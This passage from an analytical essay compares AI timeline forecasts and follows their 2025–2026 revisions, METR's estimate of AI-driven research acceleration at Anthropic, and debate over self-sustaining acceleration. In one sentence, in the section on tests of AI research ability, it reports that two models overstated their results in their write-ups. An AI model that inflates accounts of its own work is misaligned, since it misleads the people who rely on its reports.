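| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings | December 2025 | Automated coder | 2029 | Required time horizon and superexponential growth |
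| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2030 | As above, with a longer required horizon |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | December 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2032 | As above |
| Kwa's model | February 2026 | AI that can do 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 | Growth in effective compute and the speed of automation |

These dates are hard to compare mainly because they refer to different milestones. An automated coder could exist years before AI can do every economic task, and AI that can do those tasks would still take time to transform the economy. So a date of 2030 for the automated coder doesn't contradict a date of 2040 for all cognitive work. Cotra's forecast hasn't strictly failed either, since someone who expects companies to adopt AI slowly could still defend a date near 2050 for her milestone.

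The dates also come from different kinds of calculation. Davidson gets 2040 by setting every parameter to his best guess. When the parameters vary, the median in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* is 2045. Lifland's model gives late 2030, but he moved the date to mid-2032 in his own forecast, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

GATE's date deserves the least weight as a prediction. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says the results are not its forecasts and the quantities are much less reliable than the general patterns. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which is about 100 times the model's starting investment. Lower spending would delay the 2034 date, while correcting the mismatch in base years would make it earlier.

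### The older models with current data

The usual explanation is that Cotra's date was too late because she underestimated growth, not because she chose the wrong anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) points out that her result barely changes if she uses only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days.

Growth mattered so much because the largest models of 2020 used about 12 orders of magnitude less compute than a typical requirement in the report. Cotra assumed that, after 2025, spending would double every two years, the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and software efficiency would double every two to three years. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. If that rate held constant from 2020, closing the gap would take roughly 31 years, until 2051.

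Actual growth has been about 10.7-fold a year, according to the Epoch AI figures that Astral Codex Ten uses. At that rate, the same total growth takes less than 12 years, and the forecast date becomes early 2032. Correcting only software efficiency growth, from about 30% a year to 200%, gives a date of 2036.

Cotra had based her estimate of software progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, then assumed a slower rate because she expected less progress on harder problems. She wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model, but it mattered more than the anchors, which were the most detailed part of her report.

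Davidson's model had a similar problem. John Crox updated it in 2025 and got a date of around 2030. Faster growth in effective compute alone moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034, although Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date to it. Crox also lowered the requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. He got the lower figure by estimating that AI could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024, then using Davidson's automation curve to work out how much more effective compute the rest would take.

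The updated model therefore extrapolates from what current AI can do, like the AI Futures Model, instead of basing its requirement on the brain. Crox's 2.5% is also a rough guess, so the new requirement is still uncertain, but it can be revised using evidence about existing systems.

### Putting a brain-based requirement into the newer model

One AI Futures Model author has pointed out that the original version used the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. A forecaster could use biological anchors for that estimate instead, without changing the rest of the model.

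OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020. With growth of 10.7-fold a year since then, the best models of November 2026 would take roughly $10^{30}$ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. The next table shows a simplified version of this swap, in which only the requirement changes. It holds future growth at Kwa's 13-fold a year and ignores any further acceleration from AI. For the time horizons, it uses METR's 27-hour figure and the power law with a slope of 0.90.

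| Requirement | Multiple of current effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of one month | 8 | August 2027 |
| Neural network anchor, short feedback | 100 | Autumn 2028 |
| Time horizon of one work-year | 120 | Autumn 2028 |
| Genome anchor | 1,000 | Mid-2029 |
| Time horizon of 125 work-years | 25,000 | Autumn 2030 |
| Neural network anchor, medium feedback | 30,000 | Late 2030 |
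| Neural network anchor, long feedback | 10 million | Early 2033 |
| Evolution anchor | 100 billion | Autumn 2036 |

The compute requirements from the two methods overlap. Lifland's horizon of 125 work-years needs almost the same effective compute as Cotra's medium anchor, and a one-year horizon needs almost the same as her short anchor. The overlap only weakly supports either method, because ranges this wide are likely to overlap somewhere. But it does show that switching from brain-based estimates to time horizons does not by itself explain why recent forecasts are so much earlier than 2050. At current growth rates, even the evolution anchor gives a date in the 2030s.

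Fast growth also makes disagreements about the compute requirement less important, since a hundredfold difference shifts the forecast by only about 22 months. The three neural network anchors span five orders of magnitude in required compute, but the dates they imply span less than five years.

In the full model, the later dates would fall even later. Because today's uplift is fixed, a higher requirement for full automation stretches out the automation curve, so AI helps less at each point along it. The slower growth in compute and staff that the model assumes from about 2030 would also delay these dates.

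The brain-based rows have an extra source of error because they depend on how much software has improved since 2020. If software efficiency had grown 5-fold a year instead of 3-fold, current models would be about 26 times closer to the requirement, which would move the forecast about 15 months earlier at 13-fold annual growth. The horizon-based rows avoid this problem because their requirement is a multiple of what the best current model has.

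The swap also changes what the compute requirement is for. Cotra's anchors estimate the compute needed for AI that could transform the economy, but AI with uneven skills might match a company's programmers with much less.

### What happens if compute slows down

Unlike a straight-line extrapolation of METR's measurements, models that use effective compute can account for a compute slowdown, whether their compute requirement is based on the brain or on a time horizon.

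A slowdown in compute growth causes a longer delay when the requirement is further away. If compute growth fell immediately from 2.6-fold to 1.25-fold a year while software efficiency kept growing 5-fold a year, reaching a one-year time horizon would take about 9 months longer, and reaching the long-feedback anchor would take about 30 months longer.

For the same requirement, the delay from slower compute growth depends on how a model treats software progress. Cotra's biological anchors model projected software progress separately, so slower compute growth would not slow it. In the AI Futures Model, less experiment compute also slows software research, so a compute slowdown can delay its forecast more than Cotra's.

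GATE is harder to use for this question because the planner chooses how much to invest. A user who wants to simulate a slowdown has to build in a reason for it, such as higher costs of expanding chip production or investors who doubt that AI will be able to do every task. This could be useful for studying why investment might fall, but it is an indirect way to study the effects of a particular slowdown.

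### What forecasters can check along the way

Every year, forecasters can compare a threshold model's projections for spending, chip prices and training compute with the actual figures, which is how they found the error in Cotra's growth rates. Checking the compute requirement takes much longer. By the calculation above, the best models passed the lifetime anchor around the end of 2024 without transforming the economy, which is good evidence against that anchor. The next test comes around 2028, when models should reach the short-feedback anchor.

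METR can measure time horizons whenever a company releases a new model, so forecasters can see within months whether the trend is continuing. But these measurements don't show how long a horizon models need to automate AI research. If models reach a one-month horizon and companies still need human programmers, forecasters will know that one month wasn't enough, but not whether the requirement is one year or 100 years.

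The AI Futures Project suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. METR's time-horizon trend goes back to 2019, so the rule would support extrapolating it until about 2033. The modern growth in training compute began around 2010, so the rule would support extrapolating it into the early 2040s. Threshold models are therefore based on a longer trend, though the physical and financial limits on compute are also better known.

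Neither approach gives much information about the order in which AI will acquire different abilities. Cotra's report has a single threshold. Davidson and Epoch AI forecast what share of tasks AI can do at each point, but Epoch AI states in its documentation that GATE doesn't specify which tasks come first. A time horizon implies that AI will manage short software tasks before long ones, but it doesn't indicate whether AI will be good at coding before it is good at choosing experiments.

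The AI Futures Model is more specific because it treats coding and research taste separately. But its forecast of the gap between automating coding and automating research taste depends on separate estimates of taste, so METR's measurements alone can't confirm that forecast.

### Which requirement is better grounded

The best argument for using the brain is that its existence shows general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation. Unlike a time horizon, this reference point doesn't depend on how someone selected and timed a set of software tasks. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about the report on his blog Cold Takes, called its method the best available at the time for making a best guess, but thought it was better for setting bounds on the date than for pinpointing it.

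The AI Futures Project says forecasts of this kind also have a "surprisingly good track record". In 1999, Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 based on the brain's processing power. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast it for 2010, but in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Many experts expected it much later. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone.

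This record is encouraging but limited. Moravec's first date was wrong, the other dates haven't arrived yet, and people remember these three forecasters partly because their predictions now look reasonable. Cotra's much more careful version gave a later date than Kurzweil or Legg. The record supports the general idea that growing compute would bring human-level AI this century, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can use the brain to estimate the compute required to within a few orders of magnitude.

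Cotra's anchors differ by 13 orders of magnitude, mainly because the brain's processing power is weak evidence of how much training an artificial network needs. Evolution and a human childhood are both reasonable analogies for training, and nothing about the brain determines which is closer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a different route to powerful AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten argues that researchers have not found such a route so far, but that he was right to expect an earlier date.

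Forecasters who use time horizons start from how well real AI systems perform on work similar to what the milestone requires. The AI Futures Project argues that this is now better evidence than a comparison with the brain. That seems right for the automated coder, because a model's success at eight-hour programming tasks is better evidence of whether it could replace programmers than an estimate of how much computation neurons perform.

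But forecasters still have to guess the required horizon and the shape of the curve beyond the tasks METR can measure. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he was quite nervous about relying so much on METR's trend, although he considered it the best single source of evidence. In Kwa's tests of the AI Futures Model, changing only the shape of the curve moved the forecast date for the automated coder by 21 years, about as much as the gap between Cotra's original date and the current forecasts.

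Both approaches also depend on effective compute being a good summary of progress. Epoch AI acknowledges in its technical paper on *GATE* that the model treats all algorithmic progress as one number, leaves out the supply and quality of data, and doesn't capture how some algorithms help more at larger scales. The AI Futures Model has similar limitations. If the last obstacle to automating research is a skill that current methods can't teach, such as learning continually on the job, companies could pass any of these thresholds and still need people to do the research.

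## How the forecasts have fared against events

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates during 2025 and to earlier dates during 2026. Following these changes requires distinguishing the output of the group's models from its members' personal forecasts, and the automated coder from later milestones.

### The medians from April 2025 to November 2026

The AI 2027 scenario describes an intelligence explosion in 2027, with AI doing AI research and progress accelerating as a result. That was earlier than the team members' median forecasts at publication. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a team member, reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, but the team kept the scenario in 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, and the article suggests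 reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

| Date | Milestone | Kind of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Personal | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Horizon-extension model | | August 2027 |
| After the 2025 corrections | Superhuman coder | Horizon-extension model | | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | AI Futures Model | 2029 | Late 2030 |
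| Before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | Personal | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Personal | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Personal | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Personal | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecast dates moved later during 2025 mostly because of corrected equations and lower projections for compute and staff, but in 2026 they moved mainly because of new data. By April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened the doubling time in their settings from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, based on METR's new task suite and results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Futures Project also cited the commercial success of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI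 companies also stood by very early dates in private as well as in public, which the group counted as weak evidence.

The August update added the uplift and revenue methods and moved the dates less. Lifland and colleagues also said their forecasts assume companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not count against the forecasts. The ranges were very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030.

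In November, the group turned to the superhuman AI researcher. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the fastest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

A superhuman AI researcher must also qualify as an automated coder, so Lifland's new view implies that his median for the automated coder moved at least two years earlier in under three months. This change is much larger than it first appears in the table, because the last row has a harder milestone than the row above it.

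The forecast dates moved earlier in all three updates of 2026. If forecasters respond fully to evidence as it comes in, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction are consistent with the group responding too slowly, but they are too few to show it.

### How closely events have followed AI 2027

The scenario also contains many predictions that forecasters can check one at a time. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated how fast each measurable quantity had moved compared with the scenario. Overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as unreliable personal assistants and increasingly independent coding agents, were on schedule.

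The individual grades varied a lot.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | A typical trajectory from the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
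| AI's speed-up of software research | Steady growth during 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario had put it at the start |

The grade for the time horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The pace is 1.04 when reality is compared with a typical run of the actual model, but only 0.66 when it is compared with the graph on the AI 2027 website, which contained the error that came to light in the exchange with titotal.

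The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped related predictions into categories before averaging, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because categories with many predictions count for more. They considered the second method worse, but the choice considerably changes the implied dates.

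In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A critique on the blog Second Thoughts argued that the overall grade of 65% was too generous. By the group's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and much of the grade came from benchmark scores and data centre construction. This is a strong objection, because the scenario's fast takeoff depends on that speed-up, and a company can build data centres on schedule without its AI doing any research.

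The reply was that the leading companies' revenue had kept growing and was now above the prediction. That answers only part of the objection, because revenue is also an indirect measure of how much AI helps with research. Revenue growth also depends heavily on one company, Anthropic. Todd calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth accelerated as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

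As more data came in, the group raised its grade to about 75% in July 2026 and to between 70% and 90% in August. If the February arithmetic is applied to that range without allowing for slowing inputs, the takeoff would start between March and October 2027. In November, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic put the measure with the worst grade about five months ahead of the scenario.

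### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

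The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for internal models. The index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. METR estimates that the new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

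That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. With other reasonable choices, including other ways of estimating how hard the test questions are, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR said this difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

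METR weighed this together with evidence it could not publish, and judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgment applies to well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is much less sure about messy work, and that some of its staff disagreed about the conclusions.

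METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thinks other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff told METR that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though they saw signs that it might soon be able to.

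Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers move faster. That reason is believable, but the removal leaves the 80% without a published calculation to support it.

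The study gave outsiders a way to judge Anthropic's statements. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI's effect on its research was less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Forecasters who relied on the public wording would have had too low a figure for August.

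### The labour uplift behind a doubling of progress

A doubling of progress implies a far larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026) worked out the size of that increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unpublished evidence.

If training compute grows no faster than before, the whole acceleration has to come from better software. At Kwa's growth rates, software efficiency would have to double 6.02 times a year instead of 2.32, or 2.6 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of two to three times.

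Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Making software progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Allowing for diminishing returns, she estimates about ten times as much, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times, although surveys of this kind have a poor record.

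This result depends heavily on the square root, which is an exponent of 0.5 on labour. In Kwa's model the exponent is about 0.2, so making software progress 2.6 times as fast would take more than a hundred times the labour, even before diminishing returns. In his model, that would mean AI already did over 99% of research tasks, which is ruled out by what staff told METR. So if METR's estimate is right, either labour matters more than Kwa assumed or AI accounts for much less than 80% of the acceleration.

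### Objections to the estimate

The best argument against METR's guess about AI's share is that a similar acceleration had happened before without AI's help. It comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar factor. That is what one would expect if Anthropic had got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did.

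On this account, each company sped up once. The growth rate of the industry's best score did not double in 2024 and then double again, as it would have if AI's help had come on top of the earlier boost. METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers fits this account fairly well.

Time horizons don't show a second doubling either. If they had kept rising in step with capability scores, a 1.9-fold acceleration should have cut their doubling time almost in half, but METR's figure in November was still 3.6 months. That figure is only weak evidence against an acceleration at Anthropic, because it covers public models from several companies and METR had changed its tasks. It does suggest that one shouldn't apply the Anthropic figure to the whole industry.

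Unlike nostalgebraist, METR had seen Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and training compute when it made its guess. METR also accepts that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, so the dispute is about what has kept progress fast since then. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. At least one Anthropic researcher disagreed with METR and favoured a factor other than AI, but the factor is removed from the report's quotation.

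The shape of the acceleration is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out because they continue along the steeper line.

Another possibility is a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph in several ways. The points fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos Preview and growth 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. On this account, progress ran at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. The graph has too few points, with error bars too large, to show which explanation is right. dprkay also notes that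 two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and that one of them considered it the biggest factor.

### What the estimate did to the AI Futures Model

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, a gain of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that gain is about 0.7.

Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Greenblatt had also expected less, between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. But the result is this surprising only if METR's central figure is right. METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate of only 1.3 times the old one, and 80% of that acceleration would be a speed-up of 1.24 times, which is within Greenblatt's range.

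The group did not have time to rebuild the model, so it filtered the simulations it already had. Each simulation uses its own random draw of the uncertain parameters and gives a date for the superhuman AI researcher and a speed-up for November 2026. The group discarded every simulation in which the November speed-up didn't match METR's estimate. The new forecast is the median date in the remaining simulations, February 2027.

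This standard method updates the forecast without anyone choosing by hand which parameters to change. If simulations with better research taste or weaker bottlenecks match the data more often, those settings become more common among the simulations that remain, and the forecast shifts accordingly.

The method assumes, however, that one of the simulations is right. When an observation had less than a 4% chance, the equations may be wrong, and filtering can't detect this because every simulation uses the same equations. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of the equations, and the observation had a 3% chance if they were right and a 30% chance if they were wrong. After the observation, the forecaster should be only 47% sure of the equations, but filtering treats them as certain.

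The few simulations that were not discarded may also match events for the wrong reason. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026 and needed to improve only a little more to surpass the best. If Anthropic's acceleration came from unusually useful coding agents or from reinforcement learning, the real AI could have much worse taste and be further from replacing researchers. Baig, Joren and Benton's test provides some evidence for this, since the best model was much worse than experienced researchers at judging research proposals.

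The group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which made the forecast later by excluding many simulations with very fast growth between the two dates. Even so, going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means AI's contribution (the speed-up minus 1) doubled about every 3.3 months.

Lifland and colleagues did not rely on filtering alone. They also made several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
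|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, matching November 2026 only | February 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's research help per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

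The simpler methods mostly leave out any further acceleration from AI, which makes them conservative in one respect. Their capability scores, staff surveys and automation figures all come from Anthropic, so a misunderstanding of that company would affect every row. A toy model by Davidson also gave 2027, but it assumes that AI progress becomes self-sustaining, which is one of the main points in dispute.

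The group published quickly because it thought the subject urgent, and acknowledged that the modelling could contain errors. It examined several explanations for the model's failure without reaching a firm conclusion. The February date is therefore best read as what the old model implies if METR is right. The group itself thinks the milestone will probably arrive sometime in 2027, a less precise forecast that gives more weight to the methods that forecast slower progress.

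### Tests of whether AI can do the research

Results are less dramatic when AI is tested directly on research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

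This is much closer to the superhuman AI researcher milestone than a coding test is, because the models had to find the idea themselves. But it is a single problem, and AI could fail it and still speed up research a lot, because a researcher with a good idea can test it much sooner if AI writes the code and runs the experiments. Epoch AI's result is therefore weak evidence against METR's estimate of current progress, and stronger evidence against the assumption that AI already has a median researcher's taste.

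OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents completed ordinary research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

With a task length of just under three hours and the usual steepness, METR's S-shaped curve converts these figures into 50% time horizons on OpenAI's tasks of about 40 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, which confirms that real research work is much harder for AI than METR's tasks. But by this estimate the horizon doubled about every four months, almost as fast as METR's. The calculation is rough, and staff may have changed which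 tasks they hand over. Still, it suggests that the gap between tests and real work was not widening much at OpenAI in 2026.

Anthropic's acceleration is compatible with OpenAI's 46%. Agents that fail half their three-hour tasks can be very useful to someone who can start many of them and discard the failures. Running so many agents takes a lot of compute, and OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. dprkay thinks such spending can double only a few more times before companies can't afford it, which would remove one source of recent gains.

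### Shorter timelines and self-sustaining acceleration

AI could automate research soon without setting off an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is close but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

He divides the feedback loop into three stages. In the first, more capable AI provides more research labour. He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he did before, because Anthropic's research labour seems to have grown very fast for a capability gain equal to two years of earlier progress.

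In the second stage, extra labour has to raise total research effort even though experiments need compute. Davidson changed his view of this stage only slightly. Progress roughly doubled while compute growth stayed the same, which is evidence against the view that labour is nearly useless without more chips. But he had always found it more plausible that compute would limit the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling doesn't test that. His first version, six days earlier, had gone further and treated the result as ruling out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold.

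The third stage turns research effort into better AI. If factors other than AI labour made progress easier in late 2025, each unit of effort now produces somewhat more progress than he had thought. Sceptics who doubt that AI provided the extra labour cannot dismiss the study entirely, because they still have to explain why progress sped up. Unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster, the remaining explanation is that research effort became more productive.

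Davidson is still unsure whether a self-sustaining acceleration will happen. Without one, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. Of the two events the AI Futures Project forecast in November, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 on recent trends alone, but the chance of automating all white-collar work before 2028 depends much more on how much progress speeds up after research is automated.

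Others accepted the direction of the revision but thought it went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if companies that did nothing to slow down were still far from one at the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks they should have moved their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration all along.
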